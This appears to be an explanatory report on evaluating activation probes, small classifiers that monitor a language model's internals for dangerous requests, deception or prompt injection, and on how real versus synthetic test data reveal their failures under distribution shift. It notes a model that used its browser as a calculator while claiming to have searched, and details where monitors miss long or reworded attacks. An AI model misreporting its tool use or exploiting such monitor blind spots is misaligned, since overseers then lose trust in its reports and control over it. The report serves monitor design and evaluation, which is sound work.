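# Testing internal predictors of language models on real and synthetic data under distribution shift

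## Internal predictors and how their inputs change after training

An internal predictor, usually called a probe, is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict something about the text or the model's behaviour, such as whether a request is dangerous or whether an answer is false. The probe learns from labelled examples while the language model stays fixed.

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio trained the first linear probes on image networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's internals to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such truth probes failed even on negated sentences. Developers still increasingly use probes to monitor running systems. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026)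 lists jailbreaks, unsafe requests and prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into the model's input) among the things these probes are used to detect.

Probes are attractive because they add little to the computing bill. A second language model that checks every conversation can double that bill. A probe reuses numbers the monitored model already computes, so the only extra expense is the probe's own arithmetic, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

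### From text to flag

When a user types a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors are called activations. The probe's designer picks one layer, often near the middle, and records its vectors x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the n tokens of the text.

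A linear probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each number in a vector, and a constant b. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, which gives one value per token, written w·xⱼ. The simplest way to get from many tokens to one value is to average:

f(S) = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then maps f(S) + b to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the monitor flags the text. Training adjusts w and b to push the scores of labelled positives towards 1 and those of negatives towards 0. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and f(S) measures how far the text's activations lie along it.

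Averaging can hide a strong signal that appears in only a few tokens. If ten tokens in a thousand each have a value of 5 and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.05. Attention pooling uses a second set of learned weights to rate each token's relevance, and tokens with higher ratings count more in the average. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest token value. Harmless padding cannot dilute this maximum, but a longer text gives more chances for a single stray token to cause a false alarm. Other probes use a single position, usually the last token, because the model can have combined information from all the earlier tokens by then.

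### Scores, thresholds and errors

Take ten requests, four of them dangerous, with the scores that some probe gives them.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.55, the probe flags three of the four dangerous requests, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the six harmless requests, a false positive rate of about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes the false positive but lowers the true positive rate to 50%. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all four dangerous requests but raises the false positive rate to 33%.

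The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. The table has four positives and six negatives, which make 24 pairs. The two highest positives each score above all six negatives, the third above five and the last above four. The positive therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.875. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

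The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while a monitor stops working. Halving all ten scores leaves the AUROC at 0.875, but no score then exceeds the threshold of 0.55. The AUROC also averages over thresholds that would raise too many false alarms in practice, because harmless traffic vastly outnumbers dangerous traffic. David and Fomin therefore report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The two measures can differ widely. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 but a true positive rate of only 43% at that false positive rate.

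The choice of negatives matters just as much. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and the probe then flagged 95–99% of deceptive responses. But the chat was unrelated to deception. Honest answers given under the same pressures as the deceptive ones would probably be harder to tell apart from lies, so the 1% rate should not be assumed to apply to them.

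### What a random split leaves untested

Developers normally divide their labelled examples into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set, choose the layer, threshold and other settings on the validation set, and reserve the test set for a final measurement. This guards against a probe that has merely memorised its examples. If the division is random, all three parts come from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test gives a guarantee only about average performance on future data from that same distribution.

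*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Randomly splitting the data would not have exposed the problem, because the training and test sets would both have contained young healthy students and old sick patients.

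Probes can also fail on requests from collections they weren't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) paired collections of harmless and malicious requests, held out a random 20%, and measured accuracies above 98% on the held-out items. They then tested the probes on collections not used in training. One probe on the model Gemma-3-27b-it scored 99.4% on its held-out items but 0.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

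HarmBench contains only malicious requests, so accuracy on it is the true positive rate at one threshold, and a different threshold might have recovered part of the loss. Comparisons that don't depend on a threshold show smaller but still substantial losses. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which holding out whole datasets from training, instead of random items, lowered the area under the curve by 8 to 16 points.

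### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a probe was trained on and those it receives in use. Statisticians classify shifts by what changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions in terms of the input x, the label y and probability P.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. This happens when a classifier of cats and dogs trained on photographs is applied to cartoons, or when a probe trained on short messages is applied to long documents. A request for malware is equally dangerous at either length, but the activations may be quite different.

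In label shift, also known as prior probability shift, the share of positives changes but the positives and negatives themselves look the same as before. Suppose a probe has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. On a test set with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it raises 910 flags, and 99% of them are right. On 100,000 real requests, of which 100 are dangerous, it flags 90 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The error rates and the AUROC are the same in both cases, so an operator who had looked only at the balanced test would not expect this drop.

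In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, a company might widen its definition of a dangerous request, so that some text previously labelled harmless is now labelled dangerous. Pure concept shift cannot be detected from unlabelled data, because the distribution of inputs stays the same.

For probes, if x stands for the activations rather than the text, the relation between x and the label can also change in a less obvious way, without anyone redefining anything. The best evidence comes from *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), in which Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's outputs were correct, using training data increasingly unlike the test data. They scored how well each probe ordered outputs by reliability, with 1 for an ideal ordering and 0 for chance. With short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe scored 0.63 on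 its own distribution, 0.46 when trained on a varied mix that excluded the test dataset, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. With long answers, excluding the test dataset lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.03, or from 0.33 to 0.14 when a language model judged correctness.

Yet linear probes still performed well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each distribution separately. The activations therefore still contained the information, but the direction that extracted it on one distribution did not carry over to others. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and correctness "appears to change". The hedge is sensible because the same results would follow if one direction worked everywhere and training on a single distribution had failed to find it. Fitting one probe to several distributions at once would help to tell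 these explanations apart.

### Why training so often finds the wrong direction

Simple geometry gives a reason to expect misses. Suppose a designer has 100 training examples, each reduced to a vector of 4,000 numbers, and finds weights w that separate the positives from the negatives. At least 3,900 independent directions are perpendicular to all 100 vectors. Adding any multiple of one of these directions to w leaves every training score unchanged, but it can greatly change the score of a new input that has a component along that direction. Held-out examples help only to the extent that they vary in ways the training examples did not, and examples held out by a random split mostly don't.

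D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They found that changing only the random seed could produce predictors that behaved differently outside the training distribution.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied the problem in an image network. They trained probes for 148 concepts, such as dog and building, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. Every training set was perfectly separable. In that case, without a penalty on large weights, no single solution is best, and the direction a probe learns depends partly on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

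They also deliberately trained probes on the wrong images. For the concept "horse", they gathered 50 horseless images that an ordinary horse probe had wrongly flagged, and used them as the positives for a second probe, so that none of its training examples contained a horse. Averaged over all the concepts, such probes still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. These percentages should not be expected to transfer from images to text, but they are a strong reason not to treat accuracy as proof that a probe has found its concept.

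A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not the property of interest. For the horse probe, it might be a meadow. Wang and colleagues found that their probes for malicious requests used vocabulary as a shortcut and wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency picked up on the language and topic of the texts, and their performance dropped by 37.9% on data from outside the training distribution.

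Some shortcuts arise because two features fit the training data equally well and training happens to pick the wrong one. Others improve the score. D'Amour and colleagues recall a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so the most accurate predictor on that data had to use it. Only images in which ink did not predict cancer could have helped, so collecting more from the same clinics would not have fixed the problem.

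### Where the training examples come from

Such examples, like positive examples of any kind, are hard to find in real data. Few users ask for help with a cyberattack, and a model may seldom deceive anyone in a way that its developers can confirm. Developers therefore often train probes on synthetic text, as McKenzie and colleagues did with examples written by GPT-4o. This introduces another difference between the training text and the text that the monitored model produces in use.

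On-policy data avoids this particular difference because the model under study generated the responses. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) illustrates the usual gap between training and test data. Its probes were trained on short true and false factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and then tested on detecting deception in Gemma 2 9B's own responses to much richer scenarios.

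There is also a theoretical reason to train on a model's own text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) concerns language models that learn to interpret another model's activations, partly by predicting the surrounding text from them. The preceding words may be enough to predict ordinary web text, whatever the model was computing, but the activations should bear more directly on what comes next when the model wrote the text itself. Switching to the model's own text raised the benchmark score modestly, from 0.244 to 0.274.

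Training on on-policy data does not fix poor generalisation. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether earlier lie detectors had failed because they were trained on lies that the model had not generated itself. They elicited lies from open models in 12 settings and trained the same models to recognise them. These detectors were whole fine-tuned models, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it included, but the AUROC on other types stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without this fine-tuning whether it had lied.

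## What real and synthetic test data can each show

Hopkins and colleagues needed several types of lie in their test data to discover that their lie detectors generalised poorly. What a test can reveal also depends on where its data come from. Test data range from text written for other purposes to text created solely for the test.

A tester could run a probe for dangerous requests on messages logged from users, which are untouched real data. Translating those messages into French, or placing each one inside a long document, makes them transformed real data. The tester could also ask a language model for 500 messages in which a farmer asks about poisons, which would be data generated from a description. Or the tester could write cases by hand, such as more harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process", which the probes of Wang and colleagues often flagged.

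| Grade of data | Cost | Certainty of labels | Tracing a drop to one cause | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched real data | Logs are hard to obtain and slow to label | Varies with the property; nobody knows the answer in advance | Poor, because many things change at once | Unforeseen failures, at realistic rates | Rare ones |
| Transformed real data | Low once the originals exist | As good as the original labels, if the edit preserves the property | Good, if the edit changes nothing else | Sensitivity to the chosen edit | Anything absent from both the originals and the edits |
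| Generated from a description | Low per item, but checking adds to it | The intended label is known, but some items don't match it | Moderate, because the generator's style comes along | Failures in rare situations that someone can describe | Situations nobody described |
| Written by hand | High per item | High for plain facts about the text, low for a model's intentions | Good with matched pairs | A suspected shortcut | Unsuspected shortcuts |

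### Untouched real data

Real data can contain problems that nobody thought to look for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes the beginnings of old ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write the next response to each, and searches these responses for misbehaviour. When OpenAI applied this method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, it found a problem that few people writing test cases from scratch would have thought of. In "calculator hacking", the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a web search.

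Real data also contains positives at their natural rate, which is usually very low. Calculator hacking was one of the more common problems after the release of GPT-5.4, and it occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. At that rate, a tester would need about 2.8 million conversations to find 1,000 natural examples. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

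Selecting difficult cases yields more positives, but the sample no longer reflects how common each kind of case is. Williams and colleagues compared their replayed conversations with real prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the hand-picked prompts 54% of the time, little better than chance. Both sets came from real users, so the sample has to be representative as well as real.

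Few testers have such a sample. Even OpenAI's sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. Researchers outside the company can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, but it produces less accurate forecasts of misbehaviour rates. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs.

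Test data can also be hard to label. A careful reader can usually tell whether a request is dangerous, but whether a response is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that real cases are often as hard to label as staged ones, or harder, because a real setting offers more innocent explanations for behaviour that looks deceptive.

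Even with perfect labels, a drop in a predictor's performance on real data is hard to explain. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains predictors of whether a model's program is correct and tests them under two shifts. In the first, the problems change from LiveCodeBench's algorithmic puzzles to BigCodeBench's practical tasks, which use software libraries. A drop here could come from the subject matter, the libraries, the length of the programs or the wording of the tasks. In the second, the problems come from the same pool and only the programming language changes, for example from Python to C++, so the language is the most likely cause of a drop.

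Harder test data can also be mistaken for a distribution shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) splits real user prompts into 192 pairs of training and test distributions. To separate difficulty from shift, it compares a model tuned on each training distribution with one tuned on the matching test distribution. If both do badly on the test prompts, the likely cause is the difficulty of the prompts rather than the shift.

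### Transformed real data

Editing real items gives every altered item a matched original. If a probe's score is lower on the altered item than on the original, the edit caused the drop, since nothing else has changed. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) applies such edits to tasks where it predicts whether a model will answer correctly. It adds typos, switches the language, lengthens the prompt and replaces the symbols that label multiple-choice options.

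Editing a test example can change its label. A request for malware is still dangerous when translated into French, but a model that answered a question correctly may get the edited version wrong. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, replacing the option symbols lowered the model's accuracy from 65% to 60%, and adding a distractor lowered it to 55%. A tester who kept the old labels would have marked the predictor wrong when it correctly predicted one of the model's new mistakes. When the label describes the model's behaviour, the tester has to run the model on the edited examples and relabel them.

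A matched pair shows that the edit caused the drop, but not how. Kramár and colleagues point out that long inputs and conversations with many turns are hard for language models as well as for probes. So if a probe misses a dangerous request inside a long document, the probe's direction may no longer fit the activations, or the model itself may no longer represent the request.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that claims of robustness based on any single measure can mislead. They measured how six kinds of altered text, including typos and scrambled word order, affected the output, activations and attention mechanism of small language models. Their warning is a reason to use the probe as well as check whether an edit changes the model's answers.

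### Data generated from a description

Generated data is most useful where real positives are scarce. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) used a language model to generate more positives from a few real ones, then trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. The generated examples improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but adding too many made the probes worse.

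That result concerns training a probe, which can tolerate more bad examples than testing one can. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) asked GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two reading tests written by people, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on reasoning about quantities). Earlier instructions produced valid questions only 25–38% of the time. After much work on the instructions, 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. Generation was cheap, but the researchers still had to discard invalid items and pay people $1,744 to answer questions.

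The valid generated questions were too easy. On DROP, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.3 on the human questions and 90.9 on the generated ones. The ranking of models also changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o came last of five on the human questions and first on the generated ones. Specialists who compared the two versions often preferred the generated items, so reading the questions would not have exposed the problem. Gill and colleagues suggest that generated questions may follow systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. On CondaQA, the human questions were also much longer than the generated ones.

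A generator's stylistic habits can give probes a shortcut. If a language model wrote all the dangerous requests and people wrote all the harmless ones, a probe can score well by recognising the author. *SHELF* (2026) cites evidence that neural search systems are also sensitive to authorship, ranking model-written text well above equivalent human text. Having the same generator write both positives and negatives removes the most obvious clue. But if the probe was trained on human text, its score could still drop on generated text because of the generator's style rather than the situation the generator was asked to describe.

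How the data is generated seems to matter most for behaviours defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form, according to a finding by Kirch and colleagues cited in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

### Cases written by hand

A person can write pairs of requests that share nearly all their words but differ in whether they are dangerous. A few dozen such pairs can show that a probe relies on vocabulary. They don't show how often this will cause errors in real use, because the author decided how common such requests are in the test data.

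People who write synthetic test scenarios normally know the right labels, but a scenario they intend as "deceptive" may not contain the behaviour that the probe is meant to detect. Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a model acts to create a false belief. They compare simpler cases to a stick insect, which misleads predators without intending to. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only be carrying out a learned response, and a model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. Some prompts also change what the model appears to believe, so that a supposed lie is sincere.

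Purpose-built tests are also often easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish test transcripts from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A probe could use the same cues to separate staged deception from ordinary chat. It would then fail when a model deceived a real user, because those cues would be absent.

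### The dispute over image classifiers

Image recognition researchers had debated the value of artificial test data years earlier. They often measured robustness by adding noise, blur or simulated fog to images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This report calls such images transformed real data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions to learn whether success on these images predicted success on newly collected photographs. One of their real test sets was ImageNetV2, which three of them had earlier helped to build by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set.

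A simple comparison would have been misleading, because a better model tends to do better on everything. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on the new images and another from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. It is estimated by fitting a straight line to the accuracies of 78 models trained without special measures for robustness, after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

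EfficientNet-L2, a model trained on 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicted that it would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but it lost only 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Positive effective robustness doesn't prove that a training method is worth using, because the method might lower accuracy on both test sets and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes.

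In tests of image classifiers, robustness to artificial corruptions only weakly predicted robustness to new photographs. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two was only 0.24 when the new photographs came from ImageNetV2. A version of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on images with noise, contrast changes, motion blur and compression averaged 51.8% accuracy on corrupted images, against 42.1% for an ordinary version. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.05 points, against −0.36 for the ordinary version, a gain of less than half a point. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted performance on the new photographs better than the average did, but training on those corruptions didn't substantially improve that performance.

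Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. Training on images artificially distorted with AugMix and DeepAugment cut this to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs of the same objects was almost unchanged, at 7.9% before and 8.0% after, so a general improvement can't explain the gain. On a separate set of 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, they found that every method that helped against artificial corruptions also helped against real blur.

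*The Many Faces of Robustness* calls its results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong given another of its experiments. Networks trained on North American shopfronts were tested on shopfronts that differed in one recorded attribute. An older camera raised the error from 27.2% to 28.6%, but moving to France raised it to 56.7%. Two data augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, gave errors in France of 55.4% and 59.1%. The experiment also shows that real data can sometimes isolate a cause if someone has recorded the relevant attributes, although the "France" label covers differences in architecture, shop design and much else.

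Taori and colleagues added the renditions and the DeepAugment models to their own collection. Models trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment had an effective robustness of more than 10 points on the renditions, but DeepAugment gave none on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, another set of new photographs. The two groups disagreed less about the measurements than about how far to generalise from them. Most plausibly, an artificial change predicts the effect of a real one when both alter the same thing. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and distorting textures helps with paintings, but neither prepares a network for photographs of shops in France.

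The way a real test set is collected can also bias its results. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis of such biases in ImageNetV2, where correcting for them reduced the drop in accuracy from 11–14 points to an estimated 3.6.

Later results are more favorable to synthetic data. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 image models with 26 methods. Simple artificial alterations of the training images worked best overall on both synthetic and real datasets, and a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others. Several shifts at once usually reduced performance more than a single shift, but when a hard shift was combined with easier ones, the hard one caused most of the drop. If this holds for probes, testing one change at a time will understate the total drop but should still identify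 its main cause.

### Does the dispute carry over to language models?

An early result for text resembled the one for images. Belinkov and Bisk, cited by Taori and colleagues, found that robustness to artificial word substitutions carried over only partly to natural ones. Recent work has instead mostly examined whether generated tests rank language models in the same order as human-made ones.

Synthetic benchmarks often rank models in much the same order as human ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.966 between its generated benchmarks and human ones, where 1 means an identical order. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) generates questions from existing documents and reaches a correlation of 0.923 with one generator. With another, the questions were too easy to separate the models.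 Almost every model scored near 100%, and the correlation between human and synthetic accuracies fell to 0.276. This result and the reversals on CondaQA suggest that difficulty is a common problem with synthetic tests.

These high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If the models differ widely in general ability, strong ones will beat weak ones on almost any reasonable test. Taori and colleagues designed effective robustness to remove this effect. Probes trained on the same activations may differ much less, so a generated test that ranks language models well might still fail to pick the best probe.

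Even when synthetic data ranks models correctly, their error rates on it can also differ from those on real data. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four models on finding road debris in real and synthetic drone images. The models ranked in the same order on both, but all four scored lower and raised more false alarms on the synthetic images. The synthetic images were therefore good enough for choosing a model, but an alarm threshold based on them would probably have been wrong for real images.

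None of these studies tested probes, so it remains open whether their findings apply to them. The evidence supports using generated data, with some caution, to compare candidate probes, but not to estimate how often a probe will be wrong in use.

### Choosing by the claim

The choice of data should follow from what the tester wants to claim:

- **"The probe will raise this many false alarms in use."** This needs a representative sample of untouched real data.
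- **"Longer inputs make the probe worse."** Lengthen real items, keep everything else fixed and compare each with its original.
- **"The probe catches a kind of request that we have hardly ever seen."** Generate examples, check them by hand and report the result only for requests of that kind.
- **"The probe is relying on certain words."** Write cases in which those words and the correct label disagree.

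Failing a valid synthetic test is strong evidence against a probe, but passing is much weaker evidence for it, because real users will send inputs that the test's designers did not anticipate.

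## Planning a test set that mixes both kinds

A developer who wants to deploy a probe usually needs to make several of these claims at once, and no single kind of data can support them all. The test set therefore has to combine real and synthetic data, and its designer has to decide beforehand what each part is for. The designer first states the claims, then lists the shifts that deployment will bring, then assigns each dataset to training, threshold setting or final testing, and finally decides how serious each type of error would be, before looking at results.

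Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They published the error rates of 16 classifiers on nine test sets, including the failures. The results informed the probes that Google then deployed on Gemini. Google still uses probes. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi lists them among the safeguards that run while that later model is in use.

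### State the claim

A usable claim specifies the inputs, the errors that matter and the acceptable rates of those errors. "The probe detects cyberattacks" specifies none of these. A better claim might be that, on inputs of up to a million tokens, a probe trained only on short requests misses at most 10% of requests for help with a cyberattack and flags at most 1% of ordinary coding requests.

The test set needs long attacks and long harmless coding requests, and the training set must contain neither. The test set also needs enough of each. With only 100 harmless inputs, a probe whose actual false positive rate is 2%, twice the 1% limit, would still flag none of them about 13% of the time.

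Kramár and colleagues had the broader aim of finding probe designs that keep working when the inputs change. They studied only one kind of misuse, cyberattacks, and only what users send. They chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests are hard to identify in this area. Such requests closely resemble the legitimate work of people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common. A test for such a probe needs both kinds of harmless request.

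### List the shifts

The next step is to list every way in which the deployed probe's inputs will differ from its training examples. For Gemini, the list includes the Google product a request comes through, the subject of the request, the number of turns in the conversation and the length of the input. Length is the most extreme difference, since the short attacks that Kramár and colleagues collected had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while Gemini accepts more than a million.

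Long inputs can worsen a language model's own performance, apart from any effect on a probe. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models and found that their performance fell as inputs grew, even when they could reproduce all the relevant evidence word for word.

Each shift needs its own positives and negatives. It helps to draw a grid with a row for each shift and columns for attacks, ordinary harmless inputs and harmless inputs that resemble attacks, so that empty cells are easy to spot. Testers most often include too few examples in the last column, which can hide a high false-positive rate. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe had an AUROC near 1.00 on the usual evaluation but flagged 98% of harmless look-alikes.

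### Assign each dataset a role

Kramár and colleagues divided their data among training, threshold setting and final testing. They also had two sets of jailbreaks, which they used only in the final test.

| Dataset | Origin | Training | Threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Mostly real user traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security requests | Chosen and labelled by security experts | Yes | No | Yes |
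| Short attacks | Chosen and labelled by security experts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations | Synthetic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Synthetic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary requests | Real coding requests joined to public code | No | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | Short harmful requests joined to public code | No | No | Yes |

Kramár and colleagues used real traffic with personal information removed, taking the training requests from one Google product and the validation and test requests from another. They also separated validation from testing by subject, putting harmless requests about coding only in the test set and using harmless requests on other subjects for validation. This makes the final test harder than a random split would, because the threshold is chosen without any harmless coding requests and then tested on them. The ordinary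 requests also included some of Gemini's own training data, so they were not all real traffic.

Experts supplied the cases that random traffic would rarely contain. The harmless ones included requests to check code for vulnerabilities, questions from students on security training sites, and questions about past security incidents, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. An attack might be a request for instructions on SQL injection, which sends commands to a database through a web form.

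Kramár and colleagues relied on synthetic data for conversations with several turns. The attacks begin with innocent or ambiguous questions and gradually become malicious. The harmless conversations develop in a similar way but never turn malicious, so a probe can't succeed just by flagging every long discussion of security. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks.

The long inputs are transformed real data. To make a harmless one, Kramár and colleagues started with a real coding request and had Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects. They kept the repositories whose licences allowed reuse and joined them together until the input was nearly as long as Gemini could accept, over 900,000 tokens on average. They put the request before or after the code. They built the long attacks in much the same way from short harmful requests, but sometimes placed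 the request just before the last repository instead of at either end. The requests and the code are real, but the combination is artificial, and no user may have sent anything quite like it.

A careful split can fail if transformed versions of the same request end up in both the training and test data. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 long attacks, but 1,711 of them contained requests that matched the short training data. Because a probe could have recognised the wording of those requests, the researchers removed these attacks, leaving 436. The published error rates are consistent with a final test set of only 231. A tester can avoid losing data this way by dividing the original requests among the three roles before lengthening them, so that every version of a request stays in the same part.

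The probe was trained without long inputs partly because of cost, but this also made the test more informative, because it measured whether the probe could handle a shift that its training did not cover. If the training set had included long inputs, a good result on them would have shown only that the probe could learn from such examples. Developers will always face some shifts that their training data does not cover, so at least one known shift should be kept out of training to test how the probe handles them.

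### Fix the cost of each error

Before anyone can choose a threshold, someone has to say how many false alarms an extra caught attack is worth, and the answer depends on what a flag leads to. Kramár and colleagues summarised it in a weighted error:

E = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here e₁ to eₖ are the error rates on the k datasets. False alarms on ordinary requests have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security requests 2. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts 25 times as much as one on a harmless security request because the researchers were willing to flag harmless security requests occasionally, but ordinary requests almost never.

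Suppose that on the validation set one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary requests and misses 8% of attacks, while a stricter one flags 0.3% and misses 11%. The weighted errors are (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 8)/55 = 1.18% and (50 × 0.3 + 5 × 11)/55 = 1.27%, so the first threshold is better. If missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, the errors would be 0.65% and 0.51%, and the stricter threshold would be better.

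These weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. If there are 1,000 ordinary requests for every attack, one percentage point of false alarms is 1,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of misses. Weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate then makes one missed attack as bad as 100 false alarms. At 100,000 ordinary requests per attack, the same weights make a miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms. A designer who starts from how bad each error is therefore needs to estimate how common attacks are before choosing the weights.

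Kramár and colleagues departed slightly from the rule of fixing error weights in advance. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the original weight led to very high miss rates. They disclose the change and publish the results for both versions, which is much better than reporting only the second. Under the first version, an attention probe that missed 92.21% of long attacks still came third of 15 classifiers, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a text classifier. The probe's other error rates, especially the heavily weighted ones on ordinary requests, were low enough to keep its weighted total low despite these misses.

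The published final totals match the individual rates only if each miss rate has a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from second place to fourth. Anyone who reports a weighted total should therefore also publish the separate rates, as Kramár and colleagues did, so that readers can apply their own weights and catch mistakes.

### What the mixture revealed

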